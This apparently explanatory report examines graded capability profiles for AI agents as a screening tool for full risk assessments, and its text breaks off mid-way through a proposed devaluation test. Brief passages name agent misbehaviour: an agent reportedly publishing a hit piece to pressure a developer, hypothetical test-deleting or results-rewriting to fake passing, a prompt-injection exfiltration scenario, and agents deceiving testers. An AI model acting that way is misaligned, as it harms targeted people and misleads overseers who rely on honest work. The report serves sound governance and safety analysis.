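# Graded capability profiles of AI agents and the decision to run a full risk assessment

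## What a capability profile is and what decision it serves

A capability profile grades an AI agent separately on each respect in which agents differ by degree, such as how far ahead it can plan or how long it can work without a person. An AI agent, in the loose sense common in the field, is a software system that takes a goal from a user and carries out a series of actions to achieve it. Philosophers and psychologists have drawn up similar profiles to compare animal minds, and AI governance researchers now draw them up for software. One proposed use is to decide which agents need a full risk assessment, a detailed study of what harm a system could cause, how likely that harm is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. These assessments are too slow and expensive to run for every agent.

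Suppose a company has three agents: one summarises documents that employees upload, one writes and runs code through a terminal (a text window for typing commands to a computer), and one trades shares on the company's account. The company can afford one full risk assessment. The agents' names are little help in choosing which one to assess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars, and a company might call either of them its trading agent. Similarly, the coding agent may run on an isolated test machine or may hold the password to the customer database.

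### Screening and full risk assessment

The company's decision has two stages. Screening is a quick check that every agent goes through to decide whether it needs a full assessment. A good screening also records which abilities caused concern, so that the assessors know where to look. The full assessment ends in a judgement that management can act on by releasing the agent, restricting it or holding it back. Passing screening therefore does not show that an agent is safe, only that someone judged a full assessment unnecessary.

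Developers already use both cheap and expensive tests. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, it described a growing suite of automated evaluations that can keep pace with frequent model updates, alongside "deep dives" by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections, and the company's leadership decides. According to the news site The Decoder, these approvals are based on reports about capabilities and safeguards. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from the research organisation METR for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, sets out the order of the stages more clearly. It starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and a threshold of general capability, and covers the heavier measures for hazardous capabilities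 separately. European rules also include a threshold. The European Commission notes that the safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

Published assessments of whole agents remain rare. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented thirty widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only four had a system card (a developer's public report on a system's abilities and safety tests) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying language model. The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no internal safety results. Some of these developers may run tests without publishing the results, so the count measures disclosure and is only weak evidence of how much testing takes place. The lack of agent-level reports still matters because, as Staufer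 and colleagues argue, the behaviours that affect safety arise from planning, tools and memory as well as from the model.

Screening can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a dangerous agent, as when the coding agent goes into service unexamined and months later follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page and sends out the company's passwords. It can also hold up a harmless agent, as when experts spend six weeks on the document summariser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name both errors when they warn against unduly burdening low-impact systems and against weak safeguards for high-impact ones. The two errors harm different people. A needless delay hurts the developer and its customers, who can usually make up the lost time, while the harm from a missed danger may reach people who never used the agent and may be permanent. When there is money for only one assessment, the second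 error also leads to the first, because assessing the summariser leaves the other two agents unassessed. A subtler error is to pick the right agent but the wrong ability, for instance to study whether the coding agent can write malicious software when the danger is in what it does unsupervised over several days.

### The parts of a profile

A *capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. If the coding agent, with good instructions and suitable tools, can find a flaw in a server and break in, it has that capability, even if no customer has ever asked for it. A *propensity* is how often a system does something it is capable of without anyone pushing it to. The same agent may be able to delete a failing test so that a program appears to work, and it may do so in one run out of a thousand or one out of five. The European code makes a similar distinction,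 and according to a summary by the law firm BCLP, it lists offensive cyber abilities and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and misalignment with human intent, unreliability and lawlessness as propensities.

An *affordance* is a tool, permission or connection through which a system can affect the world. The coding agent's affordances are its terminal, its right to change files and its network connection. Without the terminal, it could still write the code for a break-in but not run it. Approval rules limit affordances without removing them. For example, Staufer and colleagues found three command-line agents that require the user's explicit confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files or executing commands.

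A *dimension* is one respect in which agents differ by degree, and a *grade* is an agent's level on it, usually a step on an ordered scale from 0 to 5. A coding agent that writes one function at a time might get a 1 on planning, while one that divides a week's project into tasks, orders them and revises the order after a failure might get a 4. An agent's *profile* is the list of its grades on all dimensions. The table gives invented profiles for the company's three agents on four dimensions. Behavioural flexibility is the ability to find new means to an end when circumstances change, and goal representation is having an internal state that stands for an outcome and guides the choice of actions towards it.

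| Agent | Planning | Behavioural flexibility | Goal representation | Autonomy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Trading agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The single score in the last column hides differences that matter to an assessor. The coding agent and the trading agent both total 13, but one is a strong planner that often stops for a person's approval, and the other is a middling planner that runs without interruption. An assessor would look for different harms in each. The sum is also doubtful as arithmetic, because grades are ordered steps, not units of one quantity. Adding them assumes that the step from 2 to 3 on planning matters as much as the step from 2 to 3 on autonomy, which may not be true.

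A profile still permits some rankings. The summariser has a lower grade than both other agents on every dimension, so it ranks last whatever weight each dimension gets. The coding agent and the trading agent can't be ranked this way, because each has a higher grade than the other on at least one dimension. To choose between them, the company must decide which dimensions matter more for the harm it fears, and it can't decide that from the grades alone.

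Grades also apply to a particular set-up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call profiles "dynamic" because new tools, memory or a new place of use can change an agent's profile while its language model stays the same. They see a case for regular reappraisal, deployment by deployment. A single product can also span several grades at once. Staufer and colleagues describe ChatGPT Agent as a single interface that ranges from answering questions to acting on websites by itself. For products that let customers build agents, they recorded the most capable version that a user could readily configure. The same convention would suit screening, because a company that grades the least capable configuration learns little about what its customers will run.

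### Why a definition of "agent" does not settle the matter

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning, so the simpler rule of assessing every agent and no other system would be hard to apply. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic uses the word only for systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. A summariser that runs every night without supervision arguably meets OpenAI's definition, but it fails Anthropic's if a programmer has specified each step. A better definition would not help the company much, because the coding agent and the trading agent would probably both meet it, and the budget covers only one assessment.

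The screening decision must be a yes or a no, so graded information has to be turned into a cut-off. Staufer and colleagues set such a cut-off to decide which products belonged in their index. A product had to reach at least the second of five levels of autonomy, be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have both write access to a computer and a free choice of tools, and be able to adapt to new tasks. Products that met all four conditions then had to pass tests of public importance and availability. Thirty of the 95 candidates remained.

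That gate was used to document prominent products, and it would work badly for choosing which agents to assess. It excludes agents confined to one domain, so it would exclude the company's trading agent however much money that agent moved. The example suggests keeping the profile separate from the cut-off, because anyone with the full list of grades can set a new cut-off for a new purpose, which they couldn't do if they knew only that a system was "not an agent".

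### From animal minds to software agents

The case against a single scale has a close precedent in the study of animals. Doctors had long placed patients with brain injuries on one scale from coma to wakefulness. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) argue against extending that scale to animals such as birds, fish and octopuses. They write that the question whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense", and they reject any single scale because it would neglect important kinds of variation.

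Birch and colleagues proposed five dimensions of animal consciousness. Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives in its surroundings, and evaluative richness is how fine-grained its good and bad feelings are. Unity is how integrated its experience is at one moment, and temporality is how integrated it is over time. Selfhood is how aware the animal is of itself as distinct from the world. They graded perceptual richness separately for each sense because elephants, for example, probably have richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed visual ones. They published sample profiles for elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish), and labelled them as conjectures.

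They also set out three difficulties, all of which arise with software too. The dimensions must have the right level of detail, since a list that captured every interesting difference would never end. They must be conceptually distinct, so that no two are the same thing under different names, though they may rise and fall together in practice. And they must allow informative comparisons, which requires a standard battery of tests that did not yet exist for animals. The right level of detail remained unsettled. *All animals are conscious in their own way*, a later survey of the field, describes a framework by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Albert Newen with ten dimensions instead of five.

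Research on AI reached a graded account by another road. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to counter the belief that developers fully control what their systems do. They drew on AI textbooks and on principal–agent theory, the economists' account of what happens when one party delegates a task to another. They declined to define agency as something a system has or lacks, and named four marks that tend to increase it, especially in combination. Each is a matter of degree:

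- *Underspecification* is the extent to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how. The coding agent has much of it if "make the login page faster" is enough of an order.
- *Directness of impact* is the extent to which its actions affect the world with no human in between. It rises when the agent can install its own changes on the live website.
- *Goal-directedness* is the extent to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, such as a shorter loading time.
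- *Long-term planning* is the extent to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate differences in agency with a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers and writes the text. A more agentic system takes only the topic and searches the related work itself, so the user no longer chooses which papers count. They distinguish agency from autonomy, by which they mean working for long periods without an operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they do one prescribed thing inside the factory and so have no agency in this sense. The paper adds that agency may emerge from general improvements in a model even when no designer set out to add it. A company that screens by reading the design documents could miss it.

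*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used the four marks to select 67 systems for its first edition, and left out products with no meaningfully higher degree of agency than the chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) had already combined the work on animals with the work on software. It represents a system's profile as a point in a five-dimensional space, notes the similarity to the work of Birch and colleagues, and takes its definition of planning from Chan and colleagues. The list of dimensions has continued to change. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, singles out "temporal coherence", which concerns an agent's memory, as a recent addition.

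### Four views on what to grade

Researchers and developers disagree about what to grade, as well as how many dimensions to use. Some grade agency as a whole. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Others would grade the inner workings, and ask whether a system represents outcomes and their value and calculates which action is best, or has merely learned which actions tend to pay off. A third approach begins with threat scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a particular harm could come about, and grades only the capabilities those scenarios require. OpenAI's framework leans this way. According to The Decoder's summary, it tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A fourth approach starts from permissions, meaning what the agent may access and whether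 a person directs it, approves its steps or only watches. The company's choice of approach may determine which agent it spends its money on. The invented grades for planning and flexibility point to the coding agent, as does a scenario in which an attacker uses it to break into servers. Permissions point to the trading agent if it can place orders without approval. The inner workings favour neither agent until somebody has examined how the two systems choose their actions.

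## Grading agency as a whole

Researchers who grade agency as a whole look at how independently an agent works, how far its actions reach and how demanding its goals are. They do not start from a list of feared harms, and they need to know little about the agent's inner workings. Dung sets out the dimensions in detail for comparing people, animals and machines, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do so to guide governance.

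### The case for grading what an observer can see

Regulators, insurers and business customers can seldom inspect the model inside an agent, and developers often publish very little about their products. The 2025 AI Agent Index found no information on third-party testing for 23 of its 30 products, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026). But anyone who uses an agent can watch what it does. Dung argues that an observer can usually tell from behaviour how far a system depends on people to start it and to give its actions an effect. He makes an exception for deception, because a future system that could model its observers' beliefs might behave differently in front of them.

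Assessors can also use visible behaviour to compare very different designs. Dung wants an account of agency that could apply to any system, whatever its material and origin. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have human-like mental states. In their example, a robot can find its way around a room without holding beliefs about it. An assessor can therefore put a Go program, a chatbot and a driverless car in one table. Criteria tied to one kind of architecture would need rewriting whenever developers moved to another.

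Grading agency may also help screeners notice harms that nobody has predicted. In February 2026 the software developer Scott Shambaugh wrote that an AI agent had tried to force him to accept its changes to an open-source project by publishing a "hit piece" about him. Free Malaysia Today reports that an anonymous person claiming to own the agent said they had only given it general instructions to contribute to such projects. The owner may have done more than they admitted, but if the account is true, no human chose the target or approved the text. A screener who graded independence and reach would have noticed that the agent could publish text on its own, while one working from a list of dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons would have had little reason to examine a program that offers improvements to free software.

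There is also a reason to expect agency and risk to rise together. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) uses the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action of the journey. The car must also avoid accidents in a split second, without consulting a controller. People therefore give up some control by setting such a system a goal and some constraints and letting it choose the means. Developers who want to sell more useful agents have an incentive to increase their agency, which also makes them harder to supervise.

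### Dung's dimensions and the meaning of "more agency"

Dung describes a minimal and a high form of most of his five dimensions.

| Dimension | Minimal form | High form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Works out which action has the best expected outcome |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Also learns about the world and relies less on built-in knowledge |
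| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | Acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned to value some outcomes as steps towards others | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | No separate lower form | Has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them |

A system is minimally goal-directed if describing it as having goals helps people predict, understand or control what it does. This standard is very low. A bacterium that avoids harmful substances meets it, and so does a chess program that seems to be after its opponent's queen. A table fails because it does nothing, and a pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state. Dung thinks that sufficiently complex language models pass, since the goal of accurate text prediction is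 the best guide to their behaviour. The high form, which he calls goal-directed control as opposed to habit, depends on how the system computes its choices.

A computer-controlled character in a video game meets his standard for minimal autonomy because it keeps acting without a prompt, which a chatbot does not do. High autonomy requires learning, because a system that runs on built-in knowledge remains largely under its designer's control. Cats have high autonomy, since they acquire new preferences during their lives. Planning also excludes hard-wired behaviour. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for good results, usually count as planning because the training favours the greatest total reward over the greatest immediate one, so they learn to take steps that are rewarded only later.

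Intentionality is the most demanding dimension. A system with beliefs must keep its information separate from its motives, combine pieces of information and adjust them to new evidence. Dung thinks that to act for reasons, the system must also be able to consider its reasons as reasons and accept or reject them. Humans can do this, and perhaps some intelligent animals can too. Dung leaves open whether there are simpler ways for a system to act for reasons of its own.

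Dung claims that the other four dimensions presuppose minimal goal-directedness. His test case is a robot that picks its movements at random. He concludes that this robot scores zero on every dimension, including autonomy and efficacy, and is not an agent. It moves without prompting and affects its surroundings, but it is not trying to achieve anything. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could be high on any one of them and low on the rest.

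This gives a screener an easy first question, but the answer will rarely exclude any system that a company would consider assessing. If language models have a minimal goal, so does the document summariser. The differences that matter for screening are at higher levels of agency, where Dung offers fewer steps. He developed the account for scientific comparison and for debates about moral status and power-seeking, and two forms per dimension may be enough for those purposes.

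He also defines precisely when one system has more agency than another. System A has more agency than system B if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. If A leads on one dimension and B on another, neither has more agency than the other. A similar comparison put the summariser below the company's other two agents.

### Six levels for each dimension

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel provide a finer scale, from 0 to 5. They adapted their autonomy levels from the engineering standard for driverless cars, which runs from no automation to full automation. The "principal" in the table below is the person or group the agent acts for.

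| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single task; the principal directly oversees all others | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
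| 3 | Does most tasks; needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Divides a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it outside them | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Works in most domains of human cognitive work |
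| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | Does every human cognitive task |

Goal complexity has several sources. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which is harder if it has more steps, more choices at each junction and more paths to follow in parallel. Setting a country's interest rate is therefore a more complex goal than turning off a light. Conflicting objectives also make a goal more complex, as when a search drone must cover a wide area on little energy. Constraints do too, because reaching an outcome is harder when the agent must avoid causing some side effect.

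The efficacy grade combines two scales, causal impact and type of environment. Causal impact is how much the agent can change its environment. A constrained agent makes small, local and temporary changes, an intermediate one makes substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one can reshape almost everything in its environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through humans who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without a human in between, and the results may be irreversible.

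| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An agent that only observes gets 0 in any environment. If the three kinds of impact and the three environments are each numbered from 1 to 3, every other agent's value is the sum of its two numbers minus 1. An agent with intermediate impact in a physical environment, for example, gets 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. One step up in impact therefore offsets one step down in environment. A program with complete control of a simulation gets 3, the same as a robot that can make only minor changes to a real room, though few safety engineers would worry equally about the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the values as rough guides for use before deployment, and say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale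 and reversibility could be added.

They also suggest measuring causal impact with "empowerment", an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. They put the boundaries between the three kinds of impact at 0.33 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Empowerment measures how much an agent can change but not whether the change matters to people, so that part of the grade has to come from the type of environment.

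### Four example profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the levels to four systems, including AlphaGo, a program that mastered the board game Go; Waymo, a driverless car; and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. They grade Claude together with tools such as control of a web browser.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
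| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The grades do not measure skill. AlphaGo played Go superbly, but it gets a low grade for goal complexity because it pursued a single goal, winning the game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a higher grade, level 3, for responding sensibly to a range of complicated requests. That grade is questionable, because level 3 requires a system to divide a complex goal into subgoals, and they also write that ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning to do this when goals were complex enough.

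Dung's rule, applied to these four dimensions, ranks three of the six possible pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has more agency than both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, and Waymo has more than AlphaGo. The rule does not rank Waymo against either language model, because Waymo is ahead on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality. It also does not rank AlphaGo against ChatGPT-3.5.

### Grading a coding agent by the same levels

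Suppose that the company's coding agent works on a machine that holds the password to the live customer database. It edits files and runs tests by itself, and needs the user's approval only to change the database, much as some command-line products in the AI Agent Index require approval for sensitive steps. With these details fixed, any remaining doubt about the agent's grades comes from the wording of the levels.

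The agent could be graded level 3 for autonomy, because it does most tasks alone and needs the user's input on the critical decision, or level 4, because in certain circumstances, whenever it is not touching the database, it does everything by itself. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples leave it unclear which level is right. They give AlphaGo a 3, although it needed people only to start and end games and deal with technical faults, and Waymo a 4, although it may ask for human assistance in unusual cases.

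Efficacy is harder to grade, because none of the three environments describes a computer on which commands take real effect. The company's files are real, so the environment is not simulated. Changes to the database are mediated, because the user must approve them, but no human stands between the agent and the other files. The environment is not physical in the ordinary sense, since the agent handles no tangible objects. Yet deleting a folder with no backup causes a lasting change with no human in between, which is what makes the physical column serious. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in the mediated column, while noting that it can act more directly by sending requests to other programs. This suggests using the mediated column for the coding agent, which would then get a 3 with intermediate impact. An assessor who gave more weight to the lasting damage would use the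 physical column and give it a 4.

Dung's account has a similar gap, because high efficacy requires successful action on the physical world. The company's trading agent could lose millions without approval and still not count as highly efficacious. A separate column for digital environments in which an agent acts directly would remove much of the doubt about how to grade such agents. It would also reduce an overlap between dimensions. Currently, a rule that a human must approve each step can lower both an agent's autonomy grade and its efficacy grade, by moving the agent from the physical to the mediated column.

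The coding agent's goal complexity is at least 4, since it can divide a week's project into many tasks and order them. It also meets part of level 5, because it can interpret a vague objective such as "Make the login page faster". But level 5 also includes unlimited creation of its own goals, which the agent lacks, so a strict reader would give it a 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already had a 4 in the 2025 preprint, so any later improvement short of unlimited goal creation falls within the same grade.

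The generality grade depends on what counts as a domain. If software development is one set of closely related tasks, the agent gets a 2, the same grade as Waymo. If writing documentation, tracing a fault and designing a page are different domains, it gets a 3, because these tasks draw on the linguistic, logical and creative abilities that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention at that level. The grade could be even higher if the assessor counted what the underlying model can do outside programming.

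The strict readings give the coding agent a profile of 3, 3, 4, 2, and the generous ones give 4, 4, 5, 3. Under Dung's rule, the agent has less agency than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools on the strict profile and more than Waymo's driverless car on the generous one. Two careful assessors could disagree this much about the same agent in the same set-up. More worked examples for each level would narrow the gap, as would a rule that assessors take the higher grade when two fit.

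### The same word on different scales

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, also proposes five dimensions, but applies them only to systems that pass an entry test. To pass, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and keep a record of the state of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots typically fail this test, so ChatGPT-3.5 would probably have no profile. Language models with tools are borderline, and whether they pass depends on how developers connect the tools.

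Bent's dimensions are environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Each has three levels: threshold, intermediate and advanced. Temporal coherence means operating consistently over time with the help of memory. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme has no separate dimension for temporal coherence or learning. A robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for goal-directed behaviour but the intermediate level for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and remembers where its charging station is. Learning is its weakest dimension, since it does not improve with experience.

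A system's environmental interaction level on this scheme depends on how well it perceives and acts, and little on what is at stake. A household robot that picks the right utensils for a recipe is at the advanced level, while a simple controller with a few fixed actions would be at the threshold level even if it ran part of a power station. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy levels would be more useful to a screener here, despite the problem with digital environments.

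The schemes diverge most on autonomy. One of Bent's examples is an automated trading system that works by itself within strict limits and has prepared responses to trouble, such as halting trades when the market is unusually volatile. Bent puts it at the threshold level because autonomy in Bent's scheme includes coping with errors and surprises. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording, it would arguably get a 4, since it does all its tasks alone in certain circumstances. Dung would give the system minimal autonomy if it started its own activity, and high autonomy only if it also relied heavily on learning. A company collecting autonomy grades from suppliers would need to know which scheme each supplier used.

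Lassiter and Bent's compendium of September 2026 collects several such scales. Besides Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, it includes a scale by Morris and colleagues that runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, and one by Feng and colleagues based on the user's role, from operator to observer. Feng and colleagues argue that designers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, so a performance test cannot show how much autonomy an agent has. The compendium also places generality under learning and adaptation, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a separate dimension. Screeners can use the compendium as a catalogue of options, but Lassiter and Bent do not say which scale to use for deciding on an assessment.

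### Grades without a trigger

Dung, Bent, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify the grades at which an agent needs a full risk assessment. A company could use any of their approaches to build a detailed profile and still have no rule for deciding when to pay for a full assessment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead want the grades to guide proportionate oversight, in which safeguards become stronger as the risk rises, and they attach different kinds of oversight to different dimensions.

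An agent at autonomy level 1 may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They consider level 5 undesirable unless the agent's effects are fully contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. On efficacy, basic controls may be enough for an agent in a simulation, but systems that act on the physical world or control critical infrastructure require comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments.

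Goal complexity determines how people can check an agent's work. If the agent has simple goals, as a document summariser does, they can compare its summaries with human-written ones. When goals are too complex for a person to judge the results directly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend layered systems of evaluation or research into the model's internal reasoning. Generality affects who should make the rules. Rules for a single sector may suit a specialised agent, but a general one can carry risks from one sector to another.

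The claims for the profiles became slightly stronger when *Nature* published the paper on 12 August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. The abstract of the 2025 preprint described an "opportunity to develop governance approaches" for developers, policymakers and the public. The new abstract, which the research digest The Living Library reproduces, describes "guidance for effective AI governance" for the same groups. Both abstracts list the same four dimensions, and neither mentions a grade at which a full assessment should begin.

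Proportionate oversight suits monitoring, which a company can increase gradually. It is less suited to a full assessment, which the company either commissions or does not. The closest thing to a trigger in the preprint is the call for impact assessments of systems that act on the physical world or control critical infrastructure. Read literally, this would cover a driverless car, but it would cover the coding agent or the trading agent only if that agent was connected to such infrastructure. The profiles are more helpful once the company has chosen an agent to assess. For example, a high grade for goal complexity tells assessors that checking outputs against instructions will not be enough.

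Other researchers have attached consequences to grades of agency. Lassiter and Bent describe a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, with levels intended as thresholds for managing risk. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) assesses agency by preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. It proposes mandatory testing, limits on agency in particular domains, an overall ceiling to prevent society-wide risks, and insurance priced by agency. It measures agency through representation engineering, which works on a model's internal states, so a regulator who adopted the proposal would need access to the model that most outside observers lack.

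## Grading how an agent works inside

A regulator with access to the model inside an agent would still have to decide what to look for. Researchers who grade mechanisms look at how the agent chooses its actions, and their main test comes from experiments on rats.

### Why similar behaviour can mislead

Suppose the company is comparing two versions of its coding agent. Both run the test suite after every edit and keep editing until the tests pass. Version A learned a routine in training, in which a failed test leads to another edit and an edit leads to another test run. Version B represents an outcome, passing tests, and works out which action will achieve it. On the company's usual projects, the two versions produce identical logs.

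Then someone moves the project to a machine where the test suite does not start. Version A repeats the same command until it runs out of time. Version B looks for another way to get passing tests, which may mean installing the missing software or rewriting the file that stores the results. An assessor who graded the earlier logs would have given both versions the same grade, although only version B can invent a method its developers never saw in testing. Version A can still do harm. If its routine includes emptying a temporary folder, it will keep emptying it after a colleague starts storing customer records there.

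Behaviour can also make an agent look less goal-directed than it is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move across a grid towards a goal square, one step at a time. They also trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's internal activity, to recover the model's picture of the grid. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the recovered one. In those cases the agent was apparently pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid, and an assessor who only counted mistakes would have graded it too low. Like Dung, Arghal and colleagues warn that a system might deceive its testers.

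### Goal-directed and habitual control

Psychologists distinguish two ways of choosing an action, and Dung uses the distinction to define his high form of goal-directedness. An agent under goal-directed control estimates which outcomes each action would bring about and how much each outcome is worth to it now. It then takes the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = sum over its possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × current value of the outcome)

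An agent under habitual control stores one value for each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest stored value. In a simple version, every new reward moves the stored value a little:

new stored value = old stored value + learning rate × (reward − old stored value)

The stored value does not record which outcome produced the reward. Suppose pressing a lever brings a food pellet one time in ten, and a pellet is worth 1. Both methods give pressing a value of 0.1, so both agents press. Now the pellet becomes unpleasant and its worth falls to −1. The goal-directed agent calculates 0.1 × −1 = −0.1 and stops. The habitual agent still has a stored value of 0.1 and keeps pressing until enough bad experiences have lowered it.

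Before the pellet loses its value, nobody can tell the two agents apart by watching them press. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) adds that one action may come from both kinds of control at once, which makes its source even harder to infer from behaviour.

### The outcome-devaluation experiment

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. They then made one group averse to the earned food and a control group averse to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the experimenters made it aversive by pairing it with an injection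 of lithium chloride, which causes illness. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

The experimenters had to withhold the food in the final test. Otherwise, a rat acting only from habit could have pressed, tasted the unpleasant pellet and learned from that to press less. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives this reason for testing without reward. The control group had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong as the other group's, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

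The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Their pressing was therefore at least partly goal-directed. If the group with an aversion to the pellets had pressed as much as the control group, that would have been evidence of a habit.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes studies in which animals adjusted to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training. However, according to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many other studies found no habit even after extensive training. An assessor therefore can't infer habitual control from how many times an agent has practised a task. Animals also seldom stop responding completely after devaluation, which suggests that habitual and goal-directed control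 can be mixed and that grades suit them better than a yes or no.

A goal-directed animal can fail the test for other reasons. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted the sucrose again before the test. The others had apparently not yet learned that they now disliked it. In 2005 the researchers trained rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After the illness, the rats did less of the second action, but they did less of the first only if they had tasted the sucrose again. Balleine and colleagues attribute the quick drop in the second action to a conditioned reaction close to the reward, a different process from the one that controls the first action. A test on the last step before a reward could therefore give a misleading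 result.

Incomplete devaluation causes a similar problem in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, analysed 107 students who had learned to press keys for money over one day or three. One of the two outcomes then became a loss. Extra training did not make the students more habitual, and most behaved in a goal-directed way. The devaluation tended to have worked less well on those who kept pressing for the losing outcome, and misunderstanding the instructions also made this more likely. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues conclude that researchers must check whether the devaluation has worked for each individual, not just on average.

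### A matching test for an AI agent

The company could run a version of the rat experiment on its coding agent:

1. *Learning.* In a practice environment, the agent learns that one command opens a red folder containing a sales report and that another opens a blue folder containing a stock report. Opening either report earns a point.
2. *Devaluation.* The testers hand the agent the sales report directly, without either command, and now it loses a point whenever it opens the report. An identical copy of the agent has the same experience with the stock report.
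3. *Check.* The testers offer both reports to each copy and confirm that it avoids the costly one.
4. *Test.* Each copy can use either command, but the folders stay closed and no points appear. Over many runs, the testers count how often each copy tries the red folder.

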